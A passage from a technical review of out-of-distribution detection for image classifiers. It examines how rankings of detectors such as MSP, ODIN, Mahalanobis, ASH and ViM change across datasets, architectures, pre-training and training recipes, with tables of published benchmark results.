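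Results for individual outlier sets and classes matter too. In the test above, ODIN accepted 22% of outliers on average but 51% in its worst set, while SNGP accepted 8% on average and 14% in its worst set. Acceptance rates can differ even more between classes within a set, as they did for NINCO's fur seals and plants.

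## Do rankings hold from one dataset to another?

ODIN accepted 4% of one outlier set and 51% of another in the test above, so its place in a ranking depends on which sets a researcher picks. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) examined how much the ranking of MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector changes between datasets. They trained a separate ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested each network with five or six outlier sets, which gave 16 pairs of datasets. They did not tune any detector on outliers, so they ran ODIN at a temperature of 1,000 without its pixel shift and Mahalanobis on the penultimate layer only.

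The table gives AUROC in percent for six of the pairs, first with all the training images and then with a tenth of them. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| ID dataset, outliers | MSP, all | ODIN, all | Mahalanobis, all | MSP, tenth | ODIN, tenth | Mahalanobis, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 89.7 |
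| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 55.8 | 52.8 | 82.3 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| Average of all 16 pairs | 88.4 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.6 |

With all the training data, Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs and ODIN on 12. ODIN also beat MSP on 14, but usually by about half a point, and a 6.7-point loss on CelebA cancelled most of those gains. Tajwar and colleagues correctly conclude that no method is consistently better than the others, but 14 wins out of 16 is unlikely to be chance. If two detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time in 16 independent tests.

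The pairs are not independent, however. Mahalanobis lost to MSP on two pairs, both with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. The OOD datasets in those pairs were CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes. Six of the 16 pairs use the resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images with the artificial noise. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on all six of these, but on only six of the other ten.

### Why the winner depends on the data

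Tajwar and colleagues built two small two-dimensional datasets to show that such reversals can occur without a bug in the code. In one, the two ID classes are clusters centred at (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers form a third cluster centred at (6.5, 6.5). All three clusters have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction.

A linear classifier puts its boundary roughly midway between the ID clusters, crossing the diagonal near (−6, −6). With two classes, the probability of the predicted class depends only on the distance $d$ from the boundary:

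$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kd}}$$

The constant $k$ depends on the size of the classifier's weights. The centres of the ID clusters are $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ from the boundary, and the centre of the outliers is $12.5\sqrt{2} \approx 17.7$ from it. With $k = 1$, the probabilities at these centres are 0.997 and 0.99999998. MSP gives every outlier a higher score than every ID point, so its AUROC is 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%, because the outliers are about 12 units from the closest cluster and a new ID point is usually well within one unit of a training point.

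The other dataset reverses the result. Most of its ID points lie on two widely spaced rings, and the outliers sit between the rings, near a few stray ID points from one class. The outliers are closer to the boundary than any ID point, so MSP gets 100%. But they are only about 1.1 units from the stray points, while neighbours on the rings are 1.0 or 1.7 units apart. Many new ring points are therefore farther from their nearest training point than the outliers are, and the nearest-point detector gets 32.5%. Using the average distance to each class raises this to 100%, so the example is evidence only against nearest-point distance.

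The results on photographs are at least consistent with this view. Mahalanobis had its largest lead over MSP, 7.4 points, when a CIFAR-100 network was given images of house numbers, which resemble none of its classes. MSP did better when the same network was tested on other small images of animals and vehicles.

### A tenth of the training data

ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 4 of the 16 pairs when Tajwar and colleagues used all the training images, but on 13 when they kept only a tenth. They attribute the change to the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis has to estimate. With a ResNet-34, which has 512 features, the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is only 5,000 images. Results from their own detector, which averages plain distances to 20 training images per class, support this explanation. It beat Mahalanobis on 4 pairs with all the data and on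 10 with a tenth. But the classifiers also became much less accurate (accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%), so the covariance matrix may be only part of the cause.

Counting wins also ignores their size. Mahalanobis lost to ODIN on 13 of 16 pairs but had almost the same average, because it led by about 30 points whenever a CIFAR network was tested on images of house numbers. A user who expected outliers of that kind would choose Mahalanobis despite its fewer wins.

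### The same pattern in OpenOOD

OpenOOD 1.5 covers far more detectors. Zhang and colleagues found that no detector was best on all the benchmarks, and some of the ranking reversals are large. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 83.34 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.09 | 83.69 | 77.14 | 87.56 |
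| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 82.57 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 81.57 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 78.68 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 81.87 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 82.38 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

ASH leads all the post-hoc detectors on both near-OOD and far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, but trails MSP by 12.8 points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours rank first on that CIFAR-10 test but fall 4.9 points behind MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. Readers of *OpenOOD* can easily miss these changes in ranking. *COMBOOD* (2026), which presents a new detector, cites the benchmark for the claim that nearest neighbours are the best post-hoc method on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and uses them as its main baseline. The ImageNet-1K results in version 1.5 of the benchmark don't support that claim.

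In OpenOOD, nearest neighbours beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on CIFAR-10 but trail it on ImageNet-1K, where the network is deeper. The reversal doesn't require a deeper network, because nearest neighbours also trail MSP on ImageNet-200, where OpenOOD uses a ResNet-18, as it does for CIFAR-10.

Rankings can also change within a single benchmark. On ImageNet-1K, ViM is 3.9 points behind MSP on near-OOD images but 7.5 points ahead on far-OOD ones. The same reversal appears on ImageNet-200 in results averaged over three training runs. ViM matched MSP on the cleaner ImageNet-OOD, so contamination in SSB-hard may exaggerate ViM's near-OOD deficit.

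Temperature scaling is the only post-hoc detector in the table that beats MSP on both groups of all four standard benchmarks. Its lead is small, ranging from 0.06 to 2.3 points.

### What a rank correlation shows

A rank correlation would summarise how well one benchmark's order predicts another's. If $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s ranks on the two benchmarks and there are $n$ detectors without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

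$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation coefficient is 1 when the orders match, −1 when they are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Nobody appears to have published these coefficients for OpenOOD's detectors, but they can be calculated from the published averages. The table uses the 19 post-hoc detectors with results on every benchmark, then leaves out the four that do worst on ImageNet-1K (the Gram-matrix detector, both versions of Mahalanobis, and RankFeat).

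| Benchmarks compared | All 19 detectors | Without the four weakest |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 near and ImageNet-1K near | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet-1K near and ImageNet-1K far | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 near and ImageNet-1K near | 0.28 | −0.09 |

Rankings carry over fairly well between the two ImageNet benchmarks, which share their outlier sets and have overlapping ID classes, but hardly at all from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K. A CIFAR-10 result can help a user identify a very poor detector, but not choose among the 15 reasonable ones. Zhang and colleagues observe that near-OOD and far-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K rise roughly in proportion. For post-hoc detectors, that relation depends heavily on the four weak ones.

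Spearman's coefficient treats a swap between two nearly tied detectors like any other swap, so noise alone moves it towards zero. Comparing the rankings from repeated training runs on the same dataset would show how high the coefficient could be despite this noise.

### Open-set recognition and larger datasets

Open-set recognition tests use held-out classes from the in-distribution dataset as outliers. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from both open-set recognition and OOD detection on both fields' tests. They used a ResNet-18, six outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and four open-set tasks, and averaged the results over five runs.

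They report a strong correlation between performance on the two tasks. Their figures for 11 scoring rules on ordinarily trained networks support this, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.83. The main exception is Generalized ODIN, which did best on the outlier sets, averaging 97.2% to MSP's 93.4%, but fell behind MSP on the open-set tasks, with 86.2% to 88.9%. Its advantage on the outlier sets may therefore have come partly from differences in style between CIFAR-10 and the other collections.

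Wang and colleagues then tested a ResNet-50 on larger images, with held-back classes of birds, cars and aircraft as well as the ImageNet outliers from SSB. Outlier Exposure, the best training method on the small datasets, was no longer the best. With the maximum logit as the score, ordinary training averaged 84.1% over the eight new-class tests, while Outlier Exposure averaged 81.0% with scene photographs as the training outliers and 74.2% with a large collection of web photographs.

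They recommend the maximum logit and energy scores because both did well at either scale. There is little large-scale evidence for this recommendation when it comes to detecting new classes. With CIFAR-10, maximum logit led MSP by 1.0 point on the outlier sets and 1.4 on the open-set tasks. With ImageNet, it led by only 0.1 points on the easy half of SSB and 0.04 on the hard half. Contamination in SSB shrinks these differences, but the lead was just as small on birds. Most of the large-scale advantage came from ImageNet-R, where maximum logit scored 86.7% and MSP 80.5%. Full-spectrum evaluation counts ImageNet-R images as ID.

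### Chance, specialisation or tuning?

The resampling experiment by Kirchheim and colleagues showed that chance can explain many small changes in ranking. Significance tests help only if they account for the right source of chance variation. *COMBOOD* reports that its gains over nearest neighbours are significant on most datasets by McNemar's test, which compares two detectors' decisions on the same images. This guards against a lucky sample of images from one outlier set, but it can't show that the gain will recur on another set. Guérin and colleagues came closer to testing that with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which counted each of 54 combinations of dataset and network as one observation.

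The larger reversals are too big to be noise from training. Nearest neighbours beat MSP by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and trail it by 1.8 on ImageNet-200, and none of the four standard deviations exceeds 0.25.

A truly specialised detector would suit some kinds of data better than others, as in the toy examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) provide the best evidence for such specialisation in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They compared 22 scores on four ID datasets and used distances between CLIP features to sort the outlier sets into near, middle and far groups. They then used a Friedman test, which works on ranks, to check whether the detectors differed, and pairwise tests to find which detectors were statistically tied with the best one.

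With VGG-13, an older convolutional network, energy and maximum logit were usually in the winning group for near outliers. For far outliers, the winners were mostly detectors that compare an image's features with class averages or measure how far those features lie from the classifier's boundaries. This pattern held broadly across three ways of training the network, which would be unlikely if the order were random. The winning groups may be too small, though, because the pairwise tests did not correct for the number of comparisons. A correction could add detectors to these groups but would not remove any. The outlier sets also include the resized LSUN with the artificial noise.

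Rankings also change on newer outlier sets. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the outliers from inside ImageNet's validation set, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that detectors that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group. This group includes ASH, which leads OpenOOD's near-OOD table for the same ID classes. Detectors related to Mahalanobis were the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also finds that the best detector changes with the ID dataset for models like CLIP, which classify images without training on the ID classes.

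Tuning can produce similar reversals even when there is no lasting difference between detectors. In a test by Tajwar and colleagues, with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and house numbers as the outliers, Mahalanobis beat ODIN by 88.1% to 81.2% without tuning. When each detector used the settings that worked best on those outliers, ODIN won by 96.2% to 94.3%. Wang and colleagues found that the best activation ceiling for ReAct also varies with the outlier set. Lee and Kang's hold-out tests show how such tuning can raise benchmark scores.

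Recent detectors still have settings specific to each dataset. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) trained networks to put the classes in a fixed order for each predicted class. Compared with 34 methods under OpenOOD, their detector came second on near-OOD images and third on far-OOD ones, averaged over three ID datasets. But they chose a different weight for the new loss on each dataset and used validation data to fit how much each position in the order counts. The detector's steady ranking is therefore evidence about the method with tuning, which a user would have to repeat on a new dataset.

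Specialisation would be useful if people could predict it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each class's features cluster and how evenly the classes are spread. Networks with similar geometry tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. They then used the geometry of VGG-13 networks to learn which detectors to shortlist for a ResNet-18, without using any outliers for the new network. Each shortlist had about eight of the 22 detectors. The performance gap to the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller for the best detector on the shortlist than for the strongest single detector.

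Part of that gain comes from having eight chances instead of one. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction was about 36% for near and middle outliers and 65% for far ones. A user without outliers would still have to pick one of the eight. On 47 ImageNet networks, the method did about as well as a random shortlist.

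## Do rankings hold across architectures and training recipes?

Detector rankings can also change when the outliers stay the same and only the classifier changes. Zhang and colleagues ran several strong post-hoc detectors on three ImageNet-1K classifiers from torchvision: the ResNet-50 used for OpenOOD's main results, a vision transformer (ViT-B), and Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in local windows. ASH and ReAct, the two best post-hoc detectors on the ResNet-50, got significantly worse on transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance performed much better on transformers than on ResNets.

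The two transformers classify ImageNet more accurately (81.1% and 81.6%) than the ResNet-50 (76.2%), so Zhang and colleagues expected them to detect outliers better too. They found no clear advantage, and suspect that most post-hoc detectors are tailored to convolutional networks.

The formulas for ASH and ReAct make this plausible. A ResNet-50's features are never negative, so small values are weak signals. A transformer's features can be negative, so ASH can erase strong signals when it sets the lowest values to zero. ASH also rescales the remaining features by a ratio of two sums, which means little when positive and negative features cancel.

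### Eleven detectors on 26 networks

Bitterwolf and colleagues made a much broader comparison on NINCO, their hand-checked outlier set, running eleven detectors on 26 convolutional networks and transformers. Twelve of these were trained only on ImageNet-1K, nine were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and five were pretrained on other large datasets, including four on captioned images.

The table shows the number of networks on which each detector accepted a smaller average share of outliers across NINCO's 64 classes than MSP did. Unlike the plain cosine detector, the relative one applies a softmax to the class similarities. KL-Matching compares an image's class probabilities with a typical profile for each class.

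| Detector | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K (of 9) | ImageNet-1K only (of 12) | All networks (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative cosine | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Cosine | 8 | 11 | 23 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| ViM | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Maximum logit | 9 | 3 | 16 |
| KL-Matching | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| ReAct | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Energy | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3 | 3 | 10 |

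Only the first three beat MSP fairly consistently. Results from a small set of networks can be misleading. Energy beat MSP on eight of the nine networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K but on only one of the twelve trained only on ImageNet-1K, so a paper that tested just one group would reach a confident conclusion that doesn't hold for the other.

ReAct did much worse than MSP on this study's ResNet-50, accepting 97.4% of outliers compared with MSP's 72.4%. Yet in OpenOOD's results, ReAct is slightly ahead of MSP on near-OOD images with the same architecture. The outlier sets overlap but aren't identical. The gap in accuracy is more telling. This ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 80.4%, about four points above OpenOOD's, so its training recipe must have been different.

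### What pre-training adds

The largest gains in the NINCO comparison came from pre-training. With each network paired with its best detector, the twelve networks trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted between 53.7% and 64.1% of outliers, and the two best were convolutional EfficientNets. The nine pre-trained on ImageNet-21K accepted between 27.5% and 53.2%, so even the worst of them did better than all twelve. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results makes both groups look better, but it can't explain this separation. The results also fit OpenOOD's finding that transformers have no inherent advantage.

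Pre-training on ImageNet-21K didn't help every detector equally. The table gives the average percentage of NINCO outliers that detectors accepted, first without and then with pre-training, for four architectures that appear in both groups.

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 69.5 → 51.9 | 60.0 → 27.5 | 69.4 → 32.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7 → 47.2 | 65.8 → 49.6 | 65.4 → 41.5 |
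| Swin V2-B | 69.9 → 51.1 | 63.9 → 62.8 | 66.5 → 54.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 65.3 → 50.7 | 62.5 → 62.9 | 72.5 → 53.5 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes the classifier more accurate, which benefits MSP, and also produces features that feature-based detectors can use. The second benefit is clear for the ViT. However, Mahalanobis gained almost nothing on the Swin network and lost slightly on the EfficientNet, although MSP improved by 15 to 19 points on both.

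The kind of pre-training also matters. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, the ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K accepted 31.2% of outliers. ViTs pre-trained on captioned images and then trained on ImageNet-1K accepted 50.5% and 53.7%, even though they were slightly more accurate classifiers. CLIP without any ImageNet training accepted at least 67% with either cosine detector.

Zhang and colleagues tried MSP and maximum logit on two pre-trained networks of ViT-Base size, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP without further training was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far-OOD images, but not clearly better on near-OOD ones. DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, beat the ordinary classifier in every test when they used it with a ready-made final layer for ImageNet.

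### Why strong detectors accept blank images

A detector's results on photographs don't carry over to blank images and other simple patterns. Relative Mahalanobis was among the steadiest detectors in the table above, but it, ViM and plain Mahalanobis each failed several of NINCO's synthetic tests on most of the 26 networks. These three were reliable on plain black, white and grey images only with a few families of pre-trained networks. Each of the cosine detectors failed several tests on only seven networks.

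Bitterwolf and colleagues don't explain the failures, but the way these detectors measure distance suggests a reason. If a class forms a Gaussian cloud in $D$ dimensions, an ordinary image of that class has an expected squared Mahalanobis distance of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)\big] = D,$$

because its natural variation adds about 1 in every direction. A blank image has no content to cause such variation. Its features could therefore sit between the classes, resembling none of them, and still be less than $D$ from the nearest class mean. The leftover that ViM measures could be small for the same reason. Cosine detectors ignore the length of the feature vector, so an image can't pass merely because it activates the network weakly.

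Pre-training fixed only some of these failures. A ConvNeXt with ViM accepted 98.0% of the horizontal-stripe images when trained only on ImageNet-1K, and none when pre-trained. Both versions accepted every black, white and grey image.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

Comparisons between architectures leave open how much of the difference comes from the architecture itself, since published networks also differ in training data and recipe. Krumpl and colleagues removed that ambiguity by testing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Besides the original network, they used:

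- 15 networks trained with adversarial attacks of different strengths
- 22 trained with various image augmentations
- 7 that first learned by contrastive or self-supervised methods
- 10 trained with modern recipes designed to raise accuracy
- 1 whose spatial filters stayed at random values

They ran 21 detectors on every network and tested them on eight outlier sets in four categories. The near-OOD and far-OOD sets were the five in OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. The "extreme" category contained MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the "synthetic" one NINCO's artificial images. They also retuned each detector on validation data, so defaults chosen for the original network can't explain poor results on the others.

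An analysis of variance then divided the differences in AUROC among the network ($M$), the detector ($D$), the outlier category ($O$) and their combinations:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \mu + M + D + O + MD + MO + DO + MDO + \varepsilon$$

The combined term $MD$ measures how well a detector suits a network. For example, if a network scores 3 points below average and a detector scores 2 points above, the pair's expected score is 1 point below average. $MD$ is the pair's actual score minus this expected score.

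| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outlier category | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| Three-way combination | 8.66% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Pairing of detector and outlier category | 5.30% |
| Pairing of network and outlier category | 3.39% |
| Remainder | 10.62% |

The pairing of network and detector explains three times as much of the variation in results as the choice of detector does. A detector's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular network.

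Part of each share is noise, because a term with many combinations fits some random variation. Dividing a share by its F-statistic gives the amount expected from noise, which here is variation between outlier sets in the same category. For the pairing of network and detector, this is $21.05/8.47$, or about 2.5 of the 21 points, so most of the effect is real. For the three-way combination, it is $8.66/1.16$, or about 7.5 of the 8.7 points, which leaves little to interpret.

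The shares also depend on which datasets and networks are tested. The pairing's share rises to about a third without the near-OOD sets, which are hard for every detector, and falls to 16.5% without the far-OOD sets. A collection with fewer adversarially trained networks would also change the shares.

### Specialists and steadier detectors

Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each of the 56 networks by average AUROC over the eight outlier sets, then averaged each detector's ranks across the networks. SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales the features without removing any, had the best average rank, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). The Gram-matrix detector had an average rank of 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). ASH, NNGuide (which combines a logit-based score with nearest neighbours) and fDBD (which measures how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries)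 also did well. MSP and temperature scaling ranked much lower.

A detector's average rank can hide large differences in its results across training recipes. SCALE, ASH and ReAct gave their best or nearly their best results on the original ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop and test detectors. On other recipes, their results ranged from excellent to mediocre. Krumpl and colleagues call such detectors specialists. Gram and fDBD varied much less, with average AUROCs only 1.7 and 2.2 points lower than on the original network. Someone who can't test detectors on their own network may be better off with a consistent one than with one that scores higher at its best.

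Gram's success is surprising because it was one of the four weakest post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD 1.5, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7%, compared with 76.0% for MSP. One likely reason for the difference is that Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, which follows the original method and reads the network's intermediate layers. Another is that their average includes digits, clothes and synthetic patterns as outliers, which a network's early layers can often separate from photographs. The study doesn't show how much each contributed. Until someone runs both implementations on the same images, OpenOOD's low score for Gram is weak evidence against the method.

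### What mixing images does to the features

The modern recipes that hurt specialists most have some ingredients in common. MixUp blends two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label between their classes in proportion to the area each image covers. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged, takes a small part $\varepsilon$ of the label's probability from the correct class, and spreads it equally over all $K$ classes.

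All three discourage extreme logits. With ordinary labels, a network can always reduce its loss by raising the correct logit relative to the rest. With label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for every other, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.9001/0.0001)$, or about 9.1. Confidently classified ID images therefore get less extreme logits, which can make them harder to distinguish from outliers.

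Krumpl and colleagues measured the effect on four of their networks: the original, one trained with MixUp, one with CutMix, and one with torchvision's later recipe, which combines MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing with stronger augmentation and weight averaging during training. In that order, the features became progressively less spread out and their vectors shorter. The share of features close to zero was more than 100 times as large in the last network as in the original. The table gives FPR95 in percent with iNaturalist as the outliers.

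| Training recipe | Accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| Later torchvision recipe | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ID contamination can't explain this decline, because iNaturalist is the cleanest of the common ImageNet outlier sets.

ReAct relies on ID images activating the original network's features at a fairly constant average level, and on outliers activating them at a lower but more variable one. Capping the features then reduces outliers' scores more than ID images' scores. Krumpl and colleagues found that this pattern changes step by step across the four recipes, and they attribute ReAct's decline to this change.

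This is probably only part of the reason, because maximum logit doesn't cap anything, yet it declined almost as steeply under MixUp and CutMix, and ReAct still led it by more than 12 points. Those recipes had narrowed the gap between the logits of ID images and outliers, which hurts both detectors. Capping made things worse only under the later torchvision recipe, which changes several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing.

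OpenOOD provides more evidence that augmentation can help one detector and hurt another. RegMixup trains on blended images alongside the ordinary ones. On ImageNet-200, it raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered ASH's from 82.4% to 79.4%. On ImageNet-1K, where OpenOOD tested only one network per recipe, RegMixup slightly improved both detectors.

Other kinds of augmentation don't have this drawback. AugMix, which never blends different images or their labels, raised ASH from 78.2% to 82.2% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. That was the best near-OOD result in the benchmark, and the four-point gain was larger than ASH's lead over MSP on the original network.

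### Measuring which detectors suit a network

If training changes which detectors work by changing the features, then measuring the features should help to choose a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier based their detector shortlists on measures of neural collapse, a pattern that researchers have observed in the last layer of well-trained classifiers. The features of each class contract towards their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the classifier's weights line up with the means. One of the study's eight measures compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

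$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. A lower value means stronger collapse.

The experiments trained two main architectures, VGG-13 and a fine-tuned ViT, each in three ways that differed in the loss or added an output for the network's confidence. Detectors based on class averages or decision boundaries did better when each class's features collapsed into a tighter cluster, while weaker collapse favoured detectors that use gradients or model the overall shape of the feature distribution. This makes sense because a class average describes a tight cluster better than a loose one.

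The best detectors also differed between the two architectures. Logit-based detectors led for near outliers on VGG-13, but most of the leading detectors on the ViT measure, as ViM does, how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. On both networks, simple scores based on class probabilities were best at catching errors on known classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that feature geometry was still linked to detector rankings after they controlled for the classifier's performance on in-distribution images. This suggests that feature geometry provides information relevant to choosing a detector that accuracy does not.

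### Is a more accurate classifier a better detector?

Many researchers have assumed that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection. Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at open-set recognition. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv found a similar link in 2023 across varied pre-trained networks, using MSP as the detector. Krumpl and colleagues object that both studies varied the architecture along with the training and tested only a few simple detectors.

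In their own results on a single architecture, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy among networks up to the original's accuracy of 76.2%, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.082. Across all the networks it was 0.04, which on its own would suggest that accuracy and detection are unrelated.

The correlation of −0.082 is very weak, but it pools all 21 detectors, whose differences obscure the trend between networks. The published averages for each network show a clearer decline. Among the 26 networks more accurate than the original, the correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is about −0.54. The table gives some examples, in percent. A1 and A1-H are modern training recipes from timm, a popular library of image models.

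| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest attack | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Adversarial, attack strength of zero | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| A1-H | 80.15 | 75.69 |
| Later torchvision recipe | 80.92 | 74.33 |

MixUp and AugMix are almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs differ by 5.6 points. Those of A1 and A1-H differ by 9.0 points. Accuracy is therefore unlikely to cause the decline. A better explanation is that the recipes that reach the highest accuracy also tend to compress the features. The rise is similarly weak evidence for an effect of accuracy, because the least accurate networks are mostly ones trained against strong attacks, and few people would choose those networks for ordinary photographs.

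The earlier findings may still hold for the networks and detectors they covered. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the share of outliers accepted by MSP fell roughly in line with rising accuracy across their 26 networks. When they used each network's best detector instead, the relation disappeared. Accuracy may therefore be a fair guide when comparing architectures for use with MSP, but a poor one when choosing a training recipe for a ResNet-50.

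Calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, is no better a guide to OOD detection performance. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of −0.17 between calibration error and AUROC, and this correlation came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks.

### Correct and incorrect ID images

Detection performance may be linked to classifier accuracy partly because some detectors give low scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, so fewer ID images look like outliers. Krumpl and colleagues tested this by splitting the ID images. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over the 56 networks and four outlier categories.

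| Detector | Correct ID images against incorrect ones | Correct ID images against outliers | Incorrect ID images against outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| Gram | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

The three detectors are almost equally good at separating correctly classified images from outliers, but they differ on misclassified images. MSP often confuses these with outliers, while Gram's scores are unrelated to whether the classifier is right. Gram therefore does no better than chance at detecting the classifier's errors on known classes.

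The overall AUROC is the average of the last two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. If nothing else changed, each extra point of accuracy would therefore add $(90.72 - 67.70)/100$, or about 0.23 points, to MSP's AUROC. Going from 76% to 81% accuracy would add only about 1.2 points. The same increase would add about 0.3 points for nearest neighbours and practically nothing for Gram. A change in the features can easily outweigh these gains.

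### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

Label noise provides another test because it can make a classifier worse without changing its architecture or training images. In 2024, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund studied its effect on small-image benchmarks, using several ID datasets and architectures. Accuracy and OOD detection were strongly correlated overall, but almost entirely because of correctly classified ID images. Detectors often confused misclassified ID images with outliers. Krumpl and colleagues also separated correctly classified from misclassified images on their own networks, and found only weak or insignificant correlations between detection and accuracy in both groups. Networks trained on noisy labels mostly have low to ordinary accuracy, so the 2024 study may have covered only the range in which detection improves with accuracy.

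In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven training methods designed to reach high accuracy despite wrong labels. They corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at several rates, trained a classifier with each method, and measured OOD detection mainly with the energy score. For each classifier, the near-OOD images came from the other CIFAR dataset, and the far-OOD images came from five datasets of digits, textures and scenes. They used no outliers for training or tuning.

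With 20% of CIFAR-100's labels corrupted, the ProMix method had the highest accuracy (82.6%) and the lowest far-OOD AUROC (51.9%, barely above chance). The least accurate method, L2B (68.8%), had the second-highest far-OOD AUROC (69.9%). With half the labels corrupted, six of the methods had accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3% but near-OOD AUROCs from 47.8% to 77.4%.

Results were mixed on datasets with naturally occurring mistakes. In Food-101N, a collection of food photographs, the most accurate method also detected outliers best. In Animal-10N, the highest AUROC (87.2%) came from a classifier with 71.7% accuracy, while the most accurate classifier (84.1%) had an AUROC of 83.0%. Across all the tests, accuracy and AUROC still had a correlation of about 0.71, so accuracy was informative on average, but not enough to choose between methods with similar accuracy.

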